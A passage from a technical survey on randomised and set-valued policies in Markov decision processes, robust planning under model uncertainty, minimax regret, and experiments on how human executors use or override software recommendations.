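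Dräger and colleagues prove that random permissions can be strictly better with an even smaller example. The executor chooses once between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns nothing. The expected reward must be at least 0.5 and the total penalty at most 0.5. Forbidding the worthless action adds a penalty of 1, and forbidding the other adds none. Always permitting the worthless action fails because the worst executor takes it and earns 0, and always forbidding it fails because the penalty is 1. Forbidding it half the time meets both limits exactly.

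Half the time, the rule in the proof permits only the action that earns 1, and the other half it permits only the worthless action. The executor never gets to choose, yet the penalty is only 0.5 because forbidding the good action carries no penalty. Permitting both actions in the second case would give the same guarantee and penalty but let the executor choose. A planner who wants to offer choice therefore has to set the penalties carefully.

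Randomness helps here because the planner has to meet a reward requirement and also stay within a penalty limit, whereas an ordinary MDP has only one goal. One fixed rule may earn too little reward and another may incur too much penalty, while a random mixture of the two meets both conditions. Dräger and colleagues compare this to planning for several objectives, where random policies can also be necessary.

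Allowing random permissions can leave the planner with no best rule. Dräger and colleagues prove this with an example in which the executor can either finish and earn 1 or wait and earn nothing. The undiscounted expected total must be at least 1, and forbidding the executor to wait adds a static penalty of 1. If the planner forbids waiting with probability $\varepsilon$ at each visit, the executor is certain to finish eventually, so the rule meets the requirement with a penalty of only $\varepsilon$. The planner can always reduce $\varepsilon$ further but can't set it to zero, because the worst executor would then wait forever, so no acceptable rule has the lowest penalty.

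The better rules are worse in practice, however. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the worst executor takes 1,000 steps on average to finish. Discounting removes the problem because it makes delay costly. The worst-case value is then

$$V=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which falls smoothly to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a requirement of 0.5, the best rule forbids waiting about 1% of the time.

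A dynamic penalty, which counts a restriction every time the executor meets it, also removes the incentive to keep lowering $\varepsilon$ in this example. The worst executor visits the state $1/\varepsilon$ times on average and incurs a penalty of $\varepsilon$ each time, so the average total is 1 for every $\varepsilon$. Whether a best random rule always exists with dynamic penalties is an open question. With fixed permissions, a best rule exists whenever any acceptable rule does, because there are only finitely many rules.

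### When the model is uncertain

Random choices can also protect against a wrong model, even if the executor follows the plan exactly. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise. The other action reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives a reward of 0, and both lead back to the start.

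If $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, a planner who always chooses the same action can guarantee nothing. A planner who tosses a coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. With $\gamma=0.9$, this guarantees a return of

$$\frac{\gamma/2}{1-\gamma^2}\approx2.37.$$

No policy can guarantee more than the coin toss, because every policy earns the same amount when $p$ is one half. The coin toss helps less if the planner knows that $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Always choosing the same action then guarantees a 40% chance of the good state at each attempt, compared with 50% for the coin toss.

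A planner who can't randomise may be able to alternate instead. If $p$ stays the same throughout, choosing the two actions in turn guarantees a return of $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^4)$, or about 2.12. This policy is deterministic but not memoryless. If $p$ could change between visits, an opponent who knew the schedule could make every attempt fail, while the coin toss would still guarantee 2.37.

These results depend on how the uncertainties about different actions are related. If the opponent can choose separately for each state-action pair, it can make both actions lead to the bad state, and tossing a coin between them doesn't help. A deterministic, memoryless policy is then always optimal. If the opponent makes one choice per state that covers all the actions there, making one action worse may make another better, and the planner may need to randomise. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov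 Decision Processes* (2025) states the usual assumption that the opponent knows the planner's probabilities but not the action drawn from them. If the opponent knew the action, the coin toss in the example would guarantee nothing.

Random choices don't always help when actions share uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies models in which all the transition probabilities are mixtures of a few underlying factors, each of which is uncertain independently of the others. These models always have an optimal deterministic policy. The most harmful version of a factor is the one that leads to the worst next states. That version is the same whichever action the planner takes, so the planner gains nothing by choosing randomly.

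Planning is harder when the best policy may be random. In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Pérez (2026) studies whether any policy can guarantee at least a given return when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty sets. When the uncertainty is separate for each state-action pair, this problem is in NP, and policy iteration solves it in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. When the uncertainty is separate only for each state, the best upper bound Pérez gives is PSPACE. A polynomial-time method that worked for every discount factor would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem.

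Vieille (2023) considers the average reward over an infinite horizon, without discounting. A deterministic, memoryless policy is still optimal if the uncertainty is separate for each state-action pair. If it is separate only for each state, an optimal policy may not exist, and when one does, it may have to use the history.

Allowing randomised policies doesn't always make the planner's problem easy. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a robust model in which the worst case for any given policy can be computed in polynomial time, but finding the best policy is NP-hard, whether or not the planner may randomise. Methods that improve a randomised policy in small steps find the optimum in ordinary MDPs, but in this model they can get stuck at a policy that is only locally best.

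### A limited number of errors in the model

The planner can also lose a lot by not randomising when the opponent has a limited budget. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a model by Mannor, Mebel and Xu in which at most $k$ of the planner's estimates are wrong. Their simplest example has two actions that should each earn 1, but an opponent can reduce one of the rewards to 0. This could represent a clinic whose staff handle one of two equally good treatments badly, without the planner knowing which. Always advising the same treatment guarantees nothing, while tossing a coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. With ten such treatments, one of them handled badly, choosing at random guarantees an expected reward of 0.9 and a fixed choice still guarantees nothing.

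Chance events in the process can sometimes replace the planner's own randomisation. Suppose patients arrive at the clinic from two districts in equal numbers. If the planner advises a different treatment for each district, it guarantees 0.5 without randomising. But a fixed policy cannot always divide the patients evenly. With three districts sending 40%, 35% and 25% of patients, the best division is 40% against 60%, which guarantees only 0.4. Tossing a coin for each patient still guarantees 0.5.

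Wu and colleagues use this difficulty to prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with two stages and a single wrong reward. In their proof, the planner must divide a list of numbers into groups with equal sums, which is a standard NP-hard problem. A planner who may randomise can avoid this problem by splitting each number equally among the groups. If only the rewards are uncertain, finding the best randomised policy takes polynomial time for any $k$.

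For two stages and one wrong reward, Wu and colleagues give a fast method that guarantees nearly a fifth of what the best deterministic policy can guarantee. In longer problems with more errors, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction unless P = NP. If the transition probabilities may be wrong, it is NP-hard to tell whether any deterministic policy guarantees more than zero, even with at most two errors. When more errors are allowed, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. This class covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?", and a planner probably can't write such a problem as an integer program of reasonable size.

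Memory can again replace some of the lost randomness. Suppose patients from both districts pass through the same waiting room before treatment. A deterministic policy without memory must then treat them all alike, so it guarantees nothing. A deterministic policy with memory can base treatment on each patient's district and still guarantee 0.5. Wu and colleagues show that the gap between deterministic policies with and without memory can be arbitrarily large.

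Even so, a planner may have good reasons to avoid both. Grand-Clément points out that a random treatment policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners. Wu and colleagues add that it is unclear who would be liable for the result. They also note that pedestrians need to predict what a self-driving car will do from what they can see, which is hard if the car acts at random or responds to earlier events. And some decisions, such as the layout of a factory, are too expensive to change with each random choice.

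The table compares the assumptions. "Fixed" means the planner doesn't randomise. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the results are for expected discounted return with finitely many states and actions.

| Assumption | Form of the optimum or worst case | Computational difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Executor may take any permitted action, permissions given | Worst executor is deterministic and memoryless | Polynomial |
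| Same executor, planner seeks the most permissive fixed rule for a total-reward requirement | A best rule exists if any rule is acceptable | NP-hard, in NP |
| Same, but the planner may draw permissions at random | With static penalties, a best rule may not exist | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Executor follows advice with known probability θ | Deterministic, memoryless advice | Polynomial |
| Adversary chooses at most k states where the executor follows advice | No general form established | APX-hard even to evaluate given advice |
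| Adversary takes over with probability α | Deterministic, memoryless policy | Polynomial for a fixed discount factor |
| Adversary blends its action with the planner's (continuous actions) | May have to be random | Requires solving a game in each state |
| Model uncertain separately for each state-action pair | Deterministic, memoryless policy | In NP; polynomial for a fixed discount factor |
| Model uncertain separately for each state, convex sets | Memoryless policy that may have to be random | In PSPACE |
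| At most k rewards wrong, random policies allowed | May have to be random | Polynomial |
| At most k rewards wrong, fixed memoryless policies only | Can be arbitrarily worse than the best random policy | NP-hard, even to approximate within a constant factor |
| At most k transition estimates wrong, fixed memoryless policies only | Can be arbitrarily worse than the best random policy | $\Sigma_2^p$-hard |

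## Whether the worst case is the right assumption

Few doctors or warehouse workers try to get the worst result they can, so a rule that guards against an executor who does may forbid choices that real executors would use well. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* raises the same objection to worst-case planning for an uncertain environment. The wind doesn't respond to a drone's control policy, so a plan made only for the most harmful wind may be too cautious.

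Planning for the worst case can prohibit many actions unnecessarily. Suppose the two-stage example has a hundred stages instead, with a reward of 10 for A and 9 for B at each, and the planner needs an expected total of at least 950. A worst-case rule can permit B at no more than 50 stages. If the executor picks B a fifth of the time when permitted, allowing B at every stage gives an expected total of 980, so none of the 50 prohibitions was necessary.

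However, the planner has to be right that the executor picks B one fifth of the time. If the executor picks B 60% of the time, permitting it everywhere gives 940, which is below the requirement. The worst-case rule meets the requirement however often the executor picks B, because its guarantee doesn't depend on a model of the executor. An executor can also notice an unnecessary prohibition in advance and object to it, whereas a wrong estimate of the executor's habits becomes apparent only after results fall short.

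### When the executor knows more than the model

The guarantee that no compliant executor can do worse than the worst-case value depends on the assumption that the executor does not use facts about the patient that are missing from the state. The proof covers executors that use the history and make random choices.

Suppose a doctor chooses once between treatments A and B. B is worth 9 to every patient. A is worth 11 to 90% of patients but only 1 to the other 10%, who have an allergy that the software doesn't record. The software therefore assigns A its average value, 10.

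| Permitted | What the doctor does | Average result |
|---|---|---:|
| A | Gives A to everyone | 10 |
| A or B | Gives B only to patients with the allergy | 10.8 |
| A or B | Picks at random | 9.5 |
| A or B | Gives B to everyone | 9 |
| A or B | Gives A only to patients with the allergy | 8.2 |

In the software's model, the worst case with both treatments permitted is 9. Even a well-meaning doctor can do worse than that by misreading the allergy test. The unrecorded allergy is the reason to offer the doctor a choice, but it also makes the guarantee invalid. To restore the guarantee, the planner would have to add the allergy to the state or know the worst outcome of each treatment for any patient.

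Straitouri and colleagues model this difference in knowledge. The human sees the full state, while the software receives a representation that may omit some of it.

### A guaranteed minimum

A planner can require a minimum return in the worst case, then choose the plan with the highest expected return among those that guarantee it. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), where the planner can't see the state directly. Instead, it estimates how likely each state is from its past actions and from observations that depend on the state.

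In their example, a robot has to mine ore that is one type with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Each type has its own mining mode, which always works on that type but ends the task in failure on the other. A safe mode works on both types, but only 60% of the time, and the robot can retry after a failure. The robot can also use a sensor to identify the type, which takes one step. A reward of 100 arrives one step after successful mining, and $\gamma=0.5$, so each step of delay halves its value.

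| Minimum required | Best plan | Expected return | Worst case |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | Use the mode for the likelier type | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | Try the safe mode twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| 12 | Try the safe mode once, then use the sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| 25 | Use the sensor at once | 25 | 25 |

Compared with using the sensor at once, lowering the minimum from 25 to 12 raises the expected return by 10, and lowering it further to 5 adds only 2 more. Any minimum above zero rules out guessing the type and keeps the expected return below 37.5.

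To apply the minimum $t$ step by step, the planner tracks how much the robot still has to earn. After $n$ steps, this is

$$\frac{t-\text{discounted payoff so far}}{\gamma^n}.$$

If the robot could be in several states with different past payoffs, the planner uses the lowest payoff. It allows an action only if the immediate reward plus the discounted best guarantee from the next step is at least that payoff, whatever state the robot is in and whatever it observes next.

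With $t=5$, the robot needs 5 at the start, 10 after one failed attempt and 20 after two. Using the sensor guarantees 25. Trying the safe mode guarantees only 12.5, because it may fail and leave the robot where it was, one step later. The robot may therefore try the safe mode at the first two steps but not at the third.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a policy achieves the minimum exactly when it uses only allowed actions, so the planner can give the executor the allowed actions as a set-valued policy with memory. In the two-stage example with a minimum of 19, this policy is the rule described earlier, which permits B at the second stage only if the executor took A at the first. Every compliant executor achieves the minimum, but it gets the highest expected return only by following the planner's recommendation among the allowed actions.

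This minimum applies to every run, which is stricter than Milani Fard and Pineau's limit on the expected return. The minimum doesn't depend on probabilities, so an accident that the robot can't avoid limits the guarantee even if it happens once in a million runs.

A planner can use the same idea with expected returns. It keeps only the rules whose worst-case value is high enough, then uses a guess about the executor to choose among them. In the two-stage example, the planner can permit B at either stage. If records suggest that doctors use B well at the first stage but carelessly at the second, it should permit B at the first. If this guess is wrong, the average result will be worse, but the modelled worst case is still 19.

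### Minimax regret

Worst-case planning gives the most weight to situations in which no plan does well. Suppose a cautious plan earns 2 in a bad year and 3 in a good one, while a bold plan earns 1 in a bad year and 20 in a good one. Worst-case planning chooses the cautious plan, which earns 1 more than the bold plan in a bad year but 17 less in a good one.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, instead judge a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for the model that turns out to be true:

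$$\text{Reg}_M(\pi)=V^*_M(s_0)-V^{\pi}_M(s_0).$$

A minimax regret policy minimizes the largest regret over all plausible models $M$. The bold plan's largest regret is 1 and the cautious plan's is 17, so the bold plan is better by this criterion. The policy still has a guarantee that holds in every plausible model, but it only limits how far the result falls below the best possible one, so the result itself may be poor.

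Rigter and colleagues work with costs, but in terms of rewards and without discounting, their equation for the regret from each state is

$$\text{Reg}^{\pi}_M(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[V^*_M(s)-Q^*_M(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_M(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{Reg}^{\pi}_M(s')\Big].$$

The difference $V^*_M(s)-Q^*_M(s,a)$ is the loss from one action if every later choice is optimal. The last term adds the losses from later choices. In the two-stage example, each B adds 1.

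Rigter and colleagues look for a policy with low regret by imagining an opponent who sees each action and then chooses the model for that step. They state that this gives the exact minimax regret policy when the uncertainty is independent for each state and action, but this may not hold even for a single decision. Suppose two actions each earn either 0 or 1, independently of each other. Always choosing the same action has a regret of up to 1, while choosing by coin toss has a regret of at most 0.5. The imagined opponent sees which action the coin selects and can make it earn 0 and the other earn 1, so the method assigns the coin toss a regret of 1 as well. The method still gives a valid upper limit on regret, and it did considerably better than earlier methods in their experiments.

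If the uncertainties depend on each other, finding the exact solution is intractable. In that case, Rigter and colleagues let the opponent change the model only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ gives a closer estimate but takes more computation.

The method was designed for uncertain costs and transitions, but its criterion, minimax regret, also makes sense for advice. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's five-state example, suppose the planner knows only that adherence is between 0.8 and 1. Recommending the route through State 2 returns at least 0.46, while recommending the baseline always returns 0.5, so worst-case planning chooses the baseline. Minimax regret favours the route through State 2, because it is never more than 0.04 below the best advice, while the baseline can be 0.05 below. However, an executor at the low end of the adherence range would then earn less than without any advice.

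Planning for regret instead of the worst case makes no difference to permissions if the planner counts only the modelled return, because a rule that permits only optimal actions then has zero regret with every compliant executor. Regret can justify offering a choice when the executor may know more than the planner. If the planner in the allergy example assumes that the doctor does at least as well as choosing at random, permitting only A could lead to a regret of 0.8, because a well-informed doctor would have achieved 10.8 with both treatments permitted. Permitting both leads to a regret of at most 0.5. A planner who minimises the maximum regret therefore permits both treatments, while a worst-case planner with the same assumption still permits only A.

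Song and Marrero's limit for blood pressure treatment combines the two approaches, because it caps the regret of the worst compliant executor.

### Choosing among equally robust policies

Several policies may have the same worst case but differ in other cases. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses those other cases to choose among them. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every possible model and better under at least one. A best-effort policy is one that no other policy strictly dominates. The paper proves that some policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case if the rewards are known and the uncertainty is separate for each state. Finding such a policy takes little more computation than ordinary robust planning.

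In the paper's example, a process starts in a state with no reward, and the goal is to reach one that earns 1 per step. One action gets there with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. If $\xi=0$, neither action reaches the rewarding state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. But the second action is better for every other value of $\xi$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=0.5$, always choosing it returns about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first action.

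This method keeps the whole worst-case guarantee, but it only breaks exact ties. If the second action's worst-case value were just 0.001 lower, the planner would have to choose the first, however much better the second was in all other cases.

The criterion also helps in choosing advice. In the two-stage example, suppose the executor's baseline is always B and it may ignore the advice completely. Every recommendation then has a worst case of 18. Advising A twice earns $18+\theta_1+\theta_2$, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the adherence levels at the two stages. No other advice does better at any adherence level, so advising A twice is the best-effort choice.

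If the reward depends only on the state, the paper's theorem covers an adversary that takes over with probability $\alpha$, because the adversary then affects only the transitions. To justify permitting B as well as A, the planner would have to count the executor's freedom as a benefit. Otherwise, permitting only A dominates every rule that also permits B.

### Experiments with sets of options

To find out how far real executors are from the worst case, researchers have to watch people choose. Milani Fard and Pineau did this with a game on a version of Wikipedia for schools. Each player got a target word and ten clicks, and tried to reach as many pages containing that word as possible. After each click, the game searched for the clicked word together with a keyword from the current page, and moved the player to one of the top eight results at random.

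They sorted the pages into 20 topics, which served as the MDP's states, and used 20 groups of keywords as actions. They estimated the probabilities from 200,000 moves by a computer player. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some played without help, while others saw words highlighted according to a set-valued policy with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The table shows the average number of pages found that contained the target word. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large between the two groups of people if the hints had no effect.

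| Target word | Computer | People without hints | People with hints | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

Each group had 67 to 123 people. The hints raised scores significantly for three of the four words, although the result for "military" would not be significant after the usual corrections for running four tests. The hints made no significant difference for "animal". The model for that word was weak, since the computer did much worse than people playing alone. Milani Fard and Pineau used seven target words but could not collect enough data for the other three.

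People with hints scored 16% to 40% more than the computer, although the policy was designed to guarantee only 90% of the optimal return in the model. These players did not behave like a worst-case executor. But the study doesn't show that offering several options helped, because no group saw hints based on a single optimal action or on randomly chosen words.

In the 2025 study by Straitouri and colleagues, the software restricted people's choices instead of offering hints. The 1,600 participants, recruited online, each played ten games against a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. Each turn, they put out one burning tile, and the fire could then spread to neighbouring tiles. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end. The top-scoring 10% received double pay, so participants had good reason to try.

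A neural network trained on 150,000 games gave each burning tile a value, which the software rescaled to between 0 and 1. The software then added a small random boost to every tile except the best, and participants could choose only tiles whose value was within $\varepsilon$ of the best. At $\varepsilon=0$ they could usually choose only the tile the network had scored highest, and at $\varepsilon=1$ they could choose any burning tile. Participants played 400 games at each setting of $\varepsilon$.

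Participants did best with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1, where their average reward was 29.65% higher than when they played without restrictions and 2.31% higher than the network's. The reward subtracts 1 for each tile that catches fire, so the first gain means that roughly 30% fewer tiles burned. Most of the improvement came from removing bad options, since people playing freely did much worse than the network, but participants still chose better among the remaining tiles than the network did.

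Straitouri and colleagues treat the human's policy as unknown, and their method has no worst-case guarantee. They find the best $\varepsilon$ by testing different values with people. Their search divides the range into intervals, tests the midpoint of each, drops the intervals that do badly and halves the rest. This works if the average reward changes gradually with $\varepsilon$, and they use the random boost to prove that it does.

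But the limit that Straitouri and colleagues prove on the rate of change is too loose to be useful. With the study's settings, it is about 1.6 million times the largest possible reward in one step. The search assumed a limit of 150 instead, and one run used 30,000 games sampled from the study's data. A hospital could not collect that many treatments just to choose $\varepsilon$. Straitouri and colleagues also caution that they tested only one toy game, and that a different $\varepsilon$ for each state might work better.

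### Overrides at work

Professionals who override software may have information, habits and aims that players of a short game do not. In the experiment at a car parts retailer described earlier, overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Kesavan and Kushwaha's paper, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), found that overrides hurt profitability for mature and declining products but not for growing ones.

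A later experiment at a chain of spare parts shops had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants changed the sales forecasts that went into a stocking algorithm, and profitability rose by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. One reason may be that the merchants corrected the algorithm's information but left the final calculation to it. Better forecasts did not necessarily mean higher profits, so a planner has to measure the return directly to know whether overrides help.

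Growing products are unlikely to explain the whole gain. Only 521 of the 17,476 products listed in the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele were in the growth stage.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet review several reasons why people override software, and these suggest different models of the executor. Workers in Alibaba's warehouses sometimes used smaller boxes than the software recommended because they could see that an item would fold, so their choices were better than the model predicted. They may also have chosen larger boxes to save effort, which could raise costs in the same way on every order. Some people prefer human judgement to an algorithm's. Others may never find out how good the advice is. For example, a doctor who decides against a biopsy may not learn whether the software was right to recommend one.

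### Modelling the executor's choice

The planner can also put an explicit model of the executor in place of the worst case. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues do this for single treatment decisions with a choice function $\delta$, which gives the probability that a doctor picks each permitted treatment for a patient with recorded characteristics $x$. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the average outcome of treatment $a$ for such patients, the value of a set-valued policy is

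$$V(\Pi;\delta)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_{a\in\Pi(x)}\delta(a\mid\Pi(x),x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big].$$

As well as a random pick, they consider a doctor who always chooses the lowest permitted dose and one who keeps to past habits. For the doctor with past habits, let $e(a\mid x)$ be the share of similar patients who received treatment $a$ in the past. Then

$$\delta(a\mid\Pi(x),x)=\frac{e(a\mid x)}{\sum_{b\in\Pi(x)}e(b\mid x)}.$$

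For example, suppose doctors used to give treatments A, B and C to 60%, 30% and 10% of such patients, and the planner now permits only B and C. The formula predicts that doctors will choose B 75% of the time and C 25%. This assumes that doctors who used to give A will divide between B and C in the same proportions as everyone else. If they all switch to C, B's share will be 30% and C's will be 70%.

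This choice function makes the value easier to estimate, because the value is then the average outcome of past patients who received a permitted treatment, adjusted for differences in their recorded characteristics. In simulations, the same sets consistently had higher values under this choice function than under a random pick, because doctors' past choices were better than chance.

The estimates assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, past treatment choices were unrelated to how each patient would have responded. This excludes cases where a doctor notices an unrecorded allergy and chooses a different treatment because of it. Under the same assumption about future choices, no choice function can beat always giving the treatment with the highest $\mu(x,a)$. The method can therefore estimate how much a choice might reduce the measured benefit, but not how much a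 doctor's private knowledge might add.

A choice can still serve aims that the outcome measure leaves out. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied one of their methods to 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment, measuring the outcome as the number of ovarian follicles that developed. Most patients had several permitted hormone doses, so a doctor could choose the lowest to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries.

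To use a choice function over several decisions, the planner can replace the minimum in the worst-case equation with a weighted average:

$$V(s)=\sum_{a\in\Pi(s)}\delta(a\mid\Pi(s),s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

This treats each choice as an independent draw. It gives the wrong average if a doctor's earlier choices help to predict later ones and also affect which states the patient reaches.

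### Evidence for a milder assumption

To replace the worst-case assumption, a planner needs to observe executors using the permission rule itself. Past treatment records show what doctors did when they had every option and no software. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues accept that they can't learn the true choice function from such records, because it depends on how doctors respond to the sets they receive. The planner could instead offer a wide set in some randomly chosen cases and a narrow one in the rest, and compare the returns. The comparison would also include the benefit of anything the executor knows that the model omits.

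The planner needs data from many executors as well as many decisions. In the two-stage example, if executors pick B an average of 0.8 times per run when the planner permits it at both stages, the average total is 19.2, above the required 19. But this average could come from 40% of doctors who always pick B and 60% who never do, and the first group's patients would get only 18. A thousand runs by ten doctors show the habits of only ten people. The spare parts experiment likewise covered thousands of products but only 24 merchants.

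The evidence needed also depends on how much harm a bad choice can do. If 300 observed decisions include no dangerous choice, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. In a process with 100 such decisions, a 1% rate gives a 63% chance of at least one dangerous choice. A planner can accept that uncertainty when the choice loses 1 point out of 1,000, but not when it could kill a patient. The planner can therefore forbid the lethal action and rely on observed behaviour only where the possible losses are small.
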